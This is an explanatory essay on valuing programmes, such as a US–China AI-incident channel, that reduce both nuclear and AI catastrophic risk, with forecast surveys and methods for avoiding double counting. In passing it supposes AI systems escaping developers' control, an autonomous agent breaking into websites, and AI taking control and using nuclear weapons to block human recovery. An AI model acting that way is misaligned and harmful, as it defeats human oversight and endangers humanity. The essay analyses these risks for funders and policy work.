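# Valuing interventions that reduce both nuclear and AI catastrophic risk without double counting

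## What it means to count a benefit twice

Advocates claim that some measures against catastrophe lower two risks at once. A crisis line between the United States and China might keep a collision at sea from growing into a nuclear war, and officials might use the same line to warn each other about an AI system that has escaped its developers' control. A measure with a claimed effect on both nuclear risk and AI risk is a *dual-benefit measure*. A funder needs to know the combined value of the two effects, and adding a nuclear specialist's estimate to an AI specialist's will often give the wrong answer. Both specialists may have counted the same war, or each may have assumed that theirs is the only danger the world faces.

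### The channel programme

A fictional programme with invented figures can illustrate the method. It spends $10 million on staff, equipment and joint exercises for a channel through which US and Chinese officials can tell each other about nuclear and AI incidents. Its designers want to prevent military crises between the two countries. If the channel also lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, that is a *co-benefit*, meaning a benefit other than the one the measure was designed or funded to produce.

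Such a programme usually makes no noticeable difference. No crisis comes, or one comes and the channel fails, or officials defuse it over an ordinary telephone. The programme's value comes from the unlikely cases in which the channel prevents a catastrophe. The standard way to quantify this is to calculate the *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Even a tiny chance of preventing an enormous loss can justify spending $10 million. But nobody can check the estimate afterwards, because a quiet decade would look the same whether the channel was useless or indispensable.

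The words "because of the channel" also imply *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happens with an action and what would have happened without it. This can be very different from the change between before and after the action. If the two governments would have built the same channel a year later unaided, the programme gets credit for only one year of the channel.

Effects this small are easier to express in *basis points*. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so a risk that falls from 5% to 4.99% has fallen by one basis point. Probability alone is not enough to compare the two catastrophes, because they may not destroy the same amount of value. Survivors of a nuclear war might rebuild, but an AI catastrophe leaves very little to rebuild if the term means an outcome in which AI systems or their misuse destroy nearly all future value. Analysts can account for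 this difference by converting both risks into lost value, the fraction of the future's expected value that a catastrophe destroys. A basis point is then 0.01% of that expected value, whichever catastrophe threatened it.

### Real measures with two claimed benefits

Crisis channels are the clearest example. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, runs a project called CATALINK on communications that could stop a conflict from starting or escalating, and a separate project on AI in nuclear command and control. *Before the first AI crisis*, by three of its staff (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), discusses the AI-incident line that US officials had announced the same month.

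Commitments to human control of nuclear launch are another kind. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (*O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, volny.centrum.cz, in Czech). This commitment may not be dual-benefit, because the danger it most directly addresses is a nuclear war set off by a machine. A nuclear analyst and an AI analyst can both list that war, and adding their lists together would count it twice.

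Verification research looks for ways one state can check that another is keeping an agreement. Researchers hope that methods and habits from nuclear inspection will carry over to AI. But Thomson and Ingram (2023), in *Is traction on nuclear risk possible?*, expect verification to be less intrusive, and therefore much easier to negotiate, for nuclear agreements than for AI agreements.

Thomson, then director of the European Leadership Network, and Ingram, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, make the broadest claim. They call great-power competition the largest single driver of human-made existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. They therefore see nuclear diplomacy as valuable both in itself and as a first step towards controls on AI, which gives it "a double importance". In a footnote, however, they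 describe the premise about great-power competition as a hypothesis that the network planned to test. Anyone who treats it as settled when valuing nuclear diplomacy is assuming most of the AI benefit.

### The US–China channel of September 2026

Close to half of the invented programme now exists on paper. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text uses "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term, instead of the Chinese text's "AI". The next exchange is due by November according to the American text, and in November according to the Chinese one. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US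 agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Nobody has yet said publicly what would count as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests one trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He says each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should reach both leaders quickly. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be near the limit of what the relationship allows, though he sees some use in dialogue for building confidence.

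US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the coming dialogue would share methods for testing models and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The channel had been announced six weeks earlier, and he was still describing it as a future step. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said in a television interview the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks includes that agreement, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026),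 from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reports that Xi called in general terms for coordination on AI safety and for human control. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes.

聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave the 27th as the date of the promised exchange on AI. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece of 24 November, still gave the month as November. In early December it remained unconfirmed whether the two sides had met. There has been more activity on the military track. Defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington at the start of November, and a maritime safety group met in Shanghai later that month. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of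 China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that a memorandum on preventing accidents was moving slowly amid differing views inside the US administration. It also said Trump and Xi were expected to meet again within days.

These events change the baseline for valuing the invented programme. The governments may build an AI-incident channel anyway, so the programme's backers can no longer compare a world with a channel to a world without one. They can claim only the difference that $10 million makes to a project already under way, which might be an earlier start or a threshold that both sides understand. That difference could be large if the official effort stalls and the programme revives it, or close to nothing if McGuire is right about the limits of the relationship.

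### Five ways to overcount

Even if the programme reduces both nuclear and AI risk, an analyst can overstate its value, or its rank among competing programmes, in five ways.

1. **Adding probabilities although both catastrophes could occur.** An analyst who simply adds the fall in nuclear risk to the fall in AI risk treats a future that faces both dangers as two futures, each of which the channel can save in full. Preventing the war in such a future achieves much less if the AI catastrophe then arrives anyway. The overstatement is slight while both risks are small and grows as they grow.

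2. **Entering one scenario under both risks.** An AI warning system mistakes a satellite launch for an attack, a commander orders a strike, and the resulting war goes into the nuclear estimate and again into the AI estimate. The overlap may be hard to find, because published estimates often give a total without the scenarios behind it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start a war are still lacking. In the running example a war of this kind counts as nuclear war and nowhere else.

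3. **Counting a cause and its consequence as separate benefits.** A proposal claims credit for fewer military crises and then, on another line, for the lower chance of nuclear war that follows from having fewer crises. One cause may have two distinct consequences, and an analyst may count both, but the cause does not then earn a third entry. Thomson and Ingram come close to this when they raise their "double importance" to a triple one, on the ground that nuclear catastrophe was in the short term the likeliest trigger for humanity's end. That likelihood is a reason why preventing nuclear war matters so much. It sets the size of the first benefit and adds no new one. (They were making a case for attention, not computing a value.)

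4. **Letting two funders each claim the whole result.** A nuclear-security foundation and an AI-safety foundation share the cost of the channel, and each tells its board that it bought the entire fall in risk. Both may be telling the truth about their counterfactual impact, if the programme would have collapsed without either of them. The two true statements still do not add up to twice the result. Funders who want shares that sum to the whole need a rule for dividing it, such as the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties might have joined.

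5. **Crediting one programme's co-benefits but not its rivals'.** A grant committee adds the AI benefit to the channel's score, then ranks the channel above a project on testing AI models without asking whether that project would also make an AI-triggered nuclear war less likely. Every benefit in the channel's column may be real, and the committee may have counted each of them once. The ranking is wrong all the same.

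A single proposal can contain several of these errors, and correcting one doesn't correct the others. For instance, a careful definition of nuclear war resolves the case of the misread satellite launch, but it doesn't stop two foundations from claiming the same success in their annual reports.

### The benefit that neither budget counts

Judging each programme only on its stated purpose avoids double counting, but it undervalues programmes that reduce both risks. Suppose one committee controls a nuclear budget and another controls an AI budget, and each has a minimum return below which it will not spend. The nuclear committee ignores the channel programme's effect on AI risk and finds the return slightly too low. The AI committee ignores the effect on nuclear war and reaches the same verdict. The programme goes unfunded, even though the two effects together would have met either committee's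 minimum.

Governments divide their work in much the same way. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue in September, and preparations for the next one took place through the two countries' trade consultations, according to 聯合新聞網. Defence officials ran the talks on crisis communications. There may be good reasons for that split, and it does not prove that a useful measure has been neglected. But an exercise in which both sides practise handling an AI failure at a nuclear command post would not belong fully to either track, and officials on each could reasonably leave it to the other.

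The two committees need one valuation of the whole programme, which counts each effect once, and then a separate agreement on who pays how much. If each committee instead counted every effect itself, each might offer to pay the full price or assume that the other will, and both would report the same success.

### The order of the work

The valuation starts with definitions. To establish what each risk includes, the analyst has to decide how to classify an AI-triggered nuclear war, and to compare the two harms, the analyst has to express both in units of lost future value. The next step is to identify shared causes, which are conditions such as a military crisis that raise the probability of both catastrophes. The analyst can then combine the two benefits through survival probability, the chance that none of the catastrophes considered occurs, and reduce the result to account for background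 risk, the dangers that the channel does not affect.

Air-quality regulators and public-health economists have long had to decide which co-benefits to count, and their rules provide a check on the total. Dividing credit and cost between funders makes sense only once there is a total, so it comes next. Two questions of judgement follow: whether the second benefit is making a weak programme look worthwhile, and how much extra weight a measure deserves for doing well under several worldviews, the sets of empirical and moral assumptions under which people rank interventions. The grants that nuclear-security funders have justified by their benefits for AI then show how the reasoning works in practice. The last step is to decide how much a decision-maker can rely on the final number.

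## Define the two catastrophes and measure both in lost future value

Nuclear war is a bigger risk than AI by some measures and a much smaller one by others. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) illustrates this. Its 169 participants were subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The nuclear results come from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, and the AI results come from a companion post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

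The median superforecaster in the tournament gave a 4% chance that by 2100 nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 2.13% chance that AI would. For extinction, which the tournament defined to include any fall in the population below 5,000, the same group gave 0.074% for nuclear weapons and 0.38% for AI. Nuclear weapons therefore seemed about twice as likely as AI to kill more than a tenth of humanity, but AI seemed about five times as likely to cause extinction.

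In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord used a third measure, the chance of an *existential catastrophe* within a century. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* explains that this includes extinction, unrecoverable collapse, and permanent dystopia. Ord estimated the chance at about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10 for AI.

| Measure | Nuclear | AI | Larger risk |
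|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity killed, by 2100 (XPT superforecasters) | 4% | 2.13% | Nuclear, about 2 times |
| Over 10% of humanity killed, by 2100 (XPT experts) | 8% | 12% | AI, 1.5 times |
| Extinction by 2100 (XPT superforecasters) | 0.074% | 0.38% | AI, about 5 times |
| Extinction by 2100 (XPT experts) | 0.55% | 3% | AI, about 5 times |
| Existential catastrophe within a century (Ord) | 0.1% | 10% | AI, 100 times |

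Which risk deserves more money depends on what someone thinks is bad about a catastrophe, even if they accept every superforecaster figure in the table.

### What each unit assumes

Counting deaths takes the fewest assumptions. It weights everyone alive today equally and leaves out people not yet born, so killing eight billion people counts as exactly twice as bad as killing four billion, and nobody has to predict whether the survivors would rebuild. But a permanent AI-run tyranny that killed no one would score zero.

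Measuring only the probability of extinction goes to the other extreme. A war that leaves 6,000 people alive is not extinction under the tournament's definition, so this measure gives it no weight, as if the survivors were certain to rebuild everything. Using it as the sole measure of importance also assumes that the end of human history is a far greater loss than the deaths involved.

Lost future value covers extinction, failed recovery and tyranny on one scale, but using it requires a position on population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may or may not come into existence. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* lists three premises in the usual argument for a very valuable future: the expected number of future people is enormous, their lives will be good on average, and a world with more good lives is better. The paper also points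 out that many people reject the conclusion that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed.

Someone who sees no loss in people never being born will judge extinction mostly by the deaths of those now living. They might still think a thousand years of tyranny would be terrible, since people would suffer it, so an AI catastrophe that enslaves humanity could be far worse to them than one that ends it. Anyone who expects the future to contain more misery than happiness can't use the scale in its ordinary form, because a fraction of a negative total no longer measures a loss.

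### The formula

For any catastrophe:

**expected loss = probability of the event × fraction of future value lost if it occurs**

The fraction compares two versions of the same future:

**fraction lost = 1 − (expected value of the future with the event ÷ expected value without it)**

A fraction of 0 means the event makes no lasting difference, and a fraction of 1 means nothing of value remains. The fraction can go above 1 if the event leads to a future worse than no future.

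The probability of a catastrophe and the fraction of future value lost must describe the same event. According to Shulman and Thornley, Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war within a century at about 5%. His estimate for existential catastrophe from nuclear war is 1 in 1,000. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that about 2% of full-scale wars would permanently destroy humanity's potential. An analyst can multiply 5% by 2% to get an expected loss of 0.1% of the future, or use the 1 in 1,000 directly. Multiplying the 1 in 1,000 by 2% would apply the same discount twice.

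### How much a nuclear war would destroy

The fraction for nuclear war has three parts. Let *e* be the chance that the war leads to extinction, *c* the chance that people survive but civilisation never recovers, and *w* the average loss if it does recover but with worse institutions or values. If extinction and permanent collapse both count as total losses, then:

**fraction lost = e + c + (1 − e − c) × w**

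The XPT gives a rough idea of *e*. Dividing the superforecasters' median for nuclear extinction by their median for nuclear catastrophe gives just under 2%, and the experts' medians give about 7%. These figures are only indications, because a ratio of two medians is not a true conditional probability. Participants who gave low numbers argued that a great-power war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live on Pacific islands or Arctic tundra that nobody would target.

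Much of the disagreement was over nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests for years. Some forecasters thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause one, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that famine after a US–Russian nuclear war would kill 5.5 billion people in expectation. Shulman's own estimate is lower but still in the billions.

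There is even less evidence for *c*, since no global industrial civilisation has ever collapsed. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe excludes any from which humanity recovers, even if recovery takes many millennia. The 2% implied by his figures therefore covers *e* and *c* together, but not *w*.

That omission could leave out most of the loss. Shulman has argued that a war that wrecked the present nuclear powers would disrupt international cooperation and might undo features of liberal democracy that exist partly by luck. It might also release stocks of biological weapons. All of this could happen without extinction or an especially severe nuclear winter. Nobody has a good way to measure how much worse such a future would be, so any value for *w* is a judgement.

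In the running example, the invented fraction for nuclear war is 10%. If *e* and *c* add up to 2%, as Ord's figures imply, then *w* has to be about 8%. A reader who thinks civilisation would recover much as it was would use a fraction closer to 2%, which would cut the nuclear benefit of any measure to about a fifth. The example also counts any war that kills many millions with nuclear weapons, including wars much smaller than the full-scale one Ord had in mind. The average over all these wars should be lower than the figure for the worst, so 10% is somewhat high.

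### How much an AI catastrophe would destroy

The running example defines an AI catastrophe as one that destroys nearly all future value, so the fraction lost is close to 100% and only the catastrophe's probability is uncertain.

AI can be expected to cause total losses more often than nuclear war because it could prevent recovery. After a nuclear war, the weapons are spent and the survivors can start again. AI systems that had taken control would still be there and could stop anyone from taking it back. The XPT figures fit this argument. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction was about 18% of their median for AI catastrophe, compared with just under 2% for nuclear weapons. For the experts, the ratios were 25% and 7%.

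However, published probabilities rarely use such a strict definition. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Disempowerment might be nearly as bad as extinction, or it might leave billions of people living well under systems they no longer control. Combining the survey's probability with a 100% loss of future value assumes that every such outcome is worthless. That assumption is even harder to justify for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because AI-caused failures of power and food supplies could kill that many people and still leave a civilisation able to rebuild.

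Denkenberger and colleagues (2022) compared AI safety work on one scale with work on resilient foods, which people could still produce if smoke blocked the sun. For the foods, they multiplied the chance of a disaster such as nuclear war by the chance that it would permanently damage humanity's prospects, then estimated how much of that damage better food supplies would prevent. They also estimated the long-term benefit of AI safety work, and divided both benefits by cost. Because almost every input was uncertain, they gave each one a range and ran the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges. The same steps would work for a crisis channel, even for someone who disagrees with their inputs.

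### The newest estimates

The XPT closed in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The most recent large set of AI forecasts is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years, and it asked separately about a world where AI progress up to 2030 is slow and one where it is rapid. The median expert's answers were:

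| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

"Slow" means that AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while "rapid" means that it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Anyone who uses a single number from the table is therefore also assuming a particular pace of AI progress.

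The best recent source for nuclear war is a little older. Open Nuclear Network (2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, and the median participant spent nine hours on its two questionnaires. The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to PR Newswire's *Will humanity achieve a century of nuclear peace?*. That threshold is close to the running example's definition of nuclear war and far below the 10% of humanity in the XPT question. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a thermonuclear war before 2070 at 11% when Shulman and Thornley consulted the site.

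Estimates of the worst outcomes vary more. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Metaculus users' mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with about 3 percentage points from AI. The paper also describes Ord's total of one in six as a probability of extinction, but Ord was estimating the probability of existential catastrophe of any kind. This mistake is common, and it matters most for nuclear war, where the probabilities of extinction and existential catastrophe may be furthest apart.

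*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A funder computing an expected loss has reason to look at the mean, because a minority with high estimates may be right and the calculation should give that possibility some weight. But the mean depends heavily on who answers. People at the Harvard event in the paper's title, who had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, gave a mean of 50.5% before it began.

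Estimates of extinction risk vary widely. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, reports that one group of AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* found that 10 of 161 forecasters in the XPT put the risk of nuclear extinction by 2100 at exactly zero, and 7 of 163 did so for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on the 38 short-range questions it checked, so their track records give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction to the experts' 3%.

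*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not use such forecasts. That may be right for a law that restricts a whole industry. But any choice a funder makes between two grants implies some view of the relative risks, and writing the numbers down at least lets other people dispute them.

### An estimate of one in 170 billion

Vasco Grilo, then a contractor for a charity that works on feeding people after global disasters, calculated in early 2024 that the annual risk of human extinction from nuclear war was 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or about one in 170 billion. The XPT superforecasters' median forecast is equivalent to about 3.6 in a million a year up to 2050, which is some 600,000 times higher.

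He got there in four steps.

1. He took a 1.31% annual chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war, from a Metaculus forecast of 29% before 2050.
2. He put the chance that the fighting would then leave the world unable to grow enough food at 4.22%. This came from a simulation of how many weapons would hit cities and how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. For the soot he combined two published estimates that differ by a factor of nearly 70.
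3. He put the chance that such a shortage would end in extinction at one in a million, on the ground that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. Multiplying the three numbers gives 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰.
4. He combined that result with a much lower figure, 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, which he had derived from deaths in past wars. He used the geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together.

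The last two steps produce nearly all of the gap. Suppose the chance of extinction after a global food shortage were one in a hundred instead of one in a million, and suppose he had skipped the averaging. The answer would be about 5.5 in a million a year, slightly above the superforecasters' median. Nothing about the likelihood of war or the severity of nuclear winter would have to change. (One in a hundred is only an illustration. There are no data for this number.)

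Critics objected to both steps. The million-year figure describes how long mammal species last in general, and it is hard to see why it should apply to a species in the middle of a global famine. Grilo replied that people are normally much safer than an ordinary mammal species and would face similar odds only once food had run short. This is a reason to think the risk would be higher than the everyday risk of human extinction, but it doesn't show that it would be one in a million. He also cited a climate scientist's guess of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 for extinction after an extremely severe nuclear winter, which is ten to a hundred times his own figure, though for a worse case.

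A more general objection to Grilo's geometric mean is that it lets a very low estimate pull a higher one down. If there is a 10% chance that the true annual risk is above 1 in 100,000, the probability used in a decision should be at least 1 in a million, however low the risk might be in the other 90% of cases. An ordinary average of Grilo's two numbers would have been nearly 50 times larger than his result.

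Grilo answered that for the superforecasters to be right, his model would have to miss 99.9998% of the risk. This is a weaker objection than it seems, because when a model gives an extremely small probability, nearly all of the real risk is likely to lie in whatever the model left out. His stronger objection is that he suspects people asked about events they don't understand tend to pick a number between 1% and 99%, or not far below 1%, when the truth could be many orders of magnitude smaller. So the superforecasters may have greatly overestimated the risk even if his model greatly underestimates it.

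Shulman's objection is the most relevant to a crisis channel. He agrees that nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone directly, and he thinks Ord's nuclear figure is too high. But he thinks most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect, through the damage a war would do to the world's institutions. Grilo's result bears only on *e* in the formula for nuclear war. Someone could accept it, set *e* to zero, and still believe that a war would destroy several percent of the future's value through *c* and *w*.

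Grilo considered this but was not persuaded. He thinks recovery is extremely likely, and he distrusts the move to less well understood harms each time researchers find that a better understood one is small. Still, he calls it a crucial question whether the extinction figure is a good guide to the long-term importance of nuclear war, and says more research on it would be valuable. He also compares his estimate with Ord's estimate of annual nuclear risk, which is about 1.7 million times higher. As he acknowledges, his estimate covers extinction and Ord's covers existential catastrophe, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is real disagreement.

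### Counting only people alive now

Shulman and Thornley propose a scale that avoids most of this argument. They want governments to value protection from catastrophe as they value safer roads, through ordinary cost-benefit analysis based on how much citizens would pay to lower their own risk of death.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" considers a package of US policies against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that costs at most $400 billion over a decade. It assumes the package lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below 9 billion, each American's risk of death falls by at least five ninths of that, or about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that is an expected 181,500 lives saved. At $7 million a life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's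 range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, which exceeds the package's cost even without counting benefits to future generations.

The figure of 0.1 points is a judgement, which the paper defends as a low bar. But on the same assumptions, a small programme costing $10 million would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by only about 1 in 65 million.

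On this scale, a nuclear war and an AI catastrophe that kill the same number of people are equally bad, whatever the chance of recovery. The relevant probability for nuclear war also changes, from the 1 in 1,000 that Ord gives for the lost-value scale to his 5%. His 10% figure for AI is then only twice the nuclear figure, instead of a hundred times it. A crisis channel that mainly affects nuclear war therefore compares much better with AI projects when the analyst counts only the living.

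Cost-benefit analysis suits a government accountable to voters, many of whom don't share the longtermist's concern for people who may never exist. It suits a private funder less well if they believe the loss of the future is the worst thing about extinction. Either scale is defensible, but switching between them partway through an analysis is a mistake. Shulman and Thornley, for example, warn against calculating a project's cost per life with future generations included, then judging it by a threshold that governments set for people alive today.

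### Scenarios that belong to both risks

Some scenarios fit under both headings. **Each should count once, under the catastrophe that does the final damage.** A war that begins with a misread satellite launch goes under nuclear war, because nuclear weapons do the killing. If an AI system fires nuclear weapons as a step towards permanent control over the survivors, the scenario goes under AI catastrophe, because the loss of control ends humanity's prospects.

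A nuclear war followed years later by an AI catastrophe counts as two events, so the fraction for nuclear war, *w*, should cover only the damage that the war itself does. Shulman fears, among other harms, that a war between the West and Russia would leave a single dictatorship to develop the most powerful AI and lock in its rule permanently. An analyst who includes that harm in both *w* and the probability of AI catastrophe counts it twice. Under the rule, it belongs to AI, and the analyst should trace separately how the war makes it more likely.

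An analyst could just as well sort scenarios by their first cause, as long as both risks are treated the same way. Sorting by final damage is more practical because it matches how forecasters usually ask about nuclear risk. The XPT question covered deaths from "incidents involving nuclear weapons", so its answers already include nuclear wars that an AI system starts.

It is harder to tell whether estimates of AI risk include nuclear war. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* could not establish whether Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI includes AI systems that destabilise nuclear strategy. In the 2026 survey, some forecasters said AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, while others rejected that idea. Adding the XPT experts' 8% for nuclear weapons to the 10% for AI under rapid progress gives 18%, but the median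 expert in the 2026 survey put a catastrophe from any cause at 15% under the same conditions. Because the two panels differ, the excess doesn't prove that they counted the same wars. An analyst who uses both figures should still check what each includes, and subtract AI-triggered nuclear war from the AI figure if it is there.

For the channel programme, the two invented inputs are:

| Catastrophe | What it includes | Future value lost (invented) |
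|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Any war that kills many millions with nuclear weapons, including one that an AI system triggers | 10% |
| AI catastrophe | An outcome in which AI systems or their misuse destroy nearly all future value, other than through nuclear war | 100% |

With these fractions, lowering the probability of AI catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points saves 0.01% of the future's value. The same reduction in the probability of nuclear war saves 0.001%, so the probability of nuclear war has to fall ten times as much to save the same value.

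## Trace the causes that nuclear war and AI catastrophe share

A crisis channel can affect the probability of nuclear war or AI catastrophe only by changing what officials know and do. Before estimating how much it reduces either probability, an analyst should draw a causal diagram, with a box for each event or condition and an arrow from each cause to its effects. An arrow means that changing the cause would change the chance of the effect, even if everything else that influences the effect stayed the same.

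The safest way to draw the diagram is backwards from the two catastrophes. The analyst asks what could happen just before each one, then what could happen before that, and adds the programme last, with arrows only to things its staff could change. People who start with the programme tend to find a route from it to every catastrophe they consider. The analyst adds numbers after drawing the arrows, because the arrows determine which numbers are needed.

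In the diagram, a shared cause has arrows leading to both catastrophes. A *direct path* connects AI and nuclear war, as when an AI warning system reports an attack that isn't happening. A programme that weakens a shared cause may lower both risks. In the running example, preventing false alarms from AI warning systems lowers only nuclear risk, even if the work requires a lot of AI expertise.

A reasonable first diagram for the channel programme has these arrows:

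| Cause | Effect | Kind of link | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power rivalry | Military crises; haste in building AI | Shared cause | Raises both |
| Military crisis | Nuclear war | Shared cause | Raises |
| Military crisis | AI catastrophe, through haste and abandoned safety talks | Shared cause | Probably raises |
| Weak communication | Crises that grow; AI incidents that spread | Shared cause | Raises both |
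| Haste | Mistaken launches; untested AI systems | Shared cause | Raises both |
| AI in warning or command systems | Nuclear war | Direct path | Could raise or lower |
| Fear of a rival's AI lead | Nuclear war | Direct path | Raises |
| Nuclear war | AI catastrophe | Direct path | Could raise or lower |

### Risk factors and common-cause failures

Toby Ord uses the term *risk factor* for something that makes existential catastrophes more likely. He took the idea from global health, where researchers count illness by disease and also estimate how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. The size of a risk factor is the total existential risk now minus what the total would be without the factor. Ord puts total existential risk at one in six and guesses that eliminating great-power war this century could remove as much as a tenth of it, which is more than one percentage point.

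The amounts of risk attributed to different factors can't simply be added. Smoking and heavy drinking both contribute to some throat cancers, and giving up either might have prevented the same case. Similarly, an AI catastrophe might require both a military crisis and a company willing to skip its safety tests. Adding separate figures for rivalry, crises and haste will count much of the same risk three times.

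Reliability engineers have a more precise model of shared causes. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) defines a *common-cause failure* as the failure of two or more components together because of a shared cause and a *coupling mechanism*. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, one as a backup for the other, and a flood disables both because they stand in the same basement. The flood is the shared cause, and the pumps' location in the same basement is the coupling mechanism.

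The simplest version is the beta-factor model, in which a fixed share of each component's failures, β, comes from the shared cause. If each pump fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If β is 10%, the shared cause alone disables both pumps 0.1% of the time. Including the times both pumps fail independently brings the total to about 0.108%, nearly eleven times the 0.01% expected if all failures were independent.

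But the beta-factor model assumes that every component fails whenever the common cause occurs, according to PTC's software documentation page *Beta Factor Model*. Most military crises end without any catastrophe, so a better analogy is a model in which external shocks occur with some frequency and each one raises every component's chance of failing. The running example works this way.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Idaho National Laboratory maintain a database of common-cause failures at commercial nuclear plants, which analysts use to estimate the models' parameters. Nobody has a database of nuclear wars or AI catastrophes, so the most useful idea to borrow from engineers is the coupling mechanism. For every shared cause, the analyst should be able to say what connects it to each catastrophe.

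### From a crisis to nuclear war

It is very hard to estimate how often a military crisis would lead to nuclear war, though it is easy to see how one could. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) describes three workshops, one of them about the United States and China, in which 36 forecasters, nuclear specialists and other experts estimated how imaginary crises in 2029 would develop. Each crisis began with 25 deaths, and participants estimated the chance that it would escalate through a series of thresholds: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region, US nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on a US state.

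In one China scenario, the highest and lowest estimates of the probability of all-out nuclear war were twenty orders of magnitude apart. Much smaller disagreements about each step can multiply into a large gap. If one person gives each of the five steps a 10% chance and another gives each 1%, their totals are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 billion.

Participants also disagreed about how a conflict would escalate to all-out war. On average, each gave a 70–75% chance that such a war, if it came, would follow the sequence of steps they considered most likely. But in every scenario, the group named five to eight different sequences as the most likely. Subject experts and professional forecasters did not differ systematically in how likely they thought escalation was.

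These results don't support any particular probability of nuclear war given a crisis, including the one in the running example. The definitions also differ, because Kwong and colleagues counted any detonation outside a state's own territory as nuclear use, even a test over the sea, whereas the example requires a war that kills many millions.

The workshops suggested that a crisis channel could target nuclear alerts. The participants' estimates implied a 40–45% chance that an adversary's alert, if one occurred, would come before 100 people had died. Alerts have happened in past crises, so analysts know more about them than about later steps in escalation. A channel might let one side explain an alert, or persuade the other not to order one.

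The evidence on communication is a little better. In Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the median expert thought that a crisis network secure against cyber-attack and open to all nuclear-armed states could cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 25%. The median superforecaster said 15%. The experts put the risk by 2045 at 5% and the superforecasters put it at 1%, so those cuts equal 1.25 and 0.15 percentage points. These estimates are opinions about a network much larger than a single US–China line.

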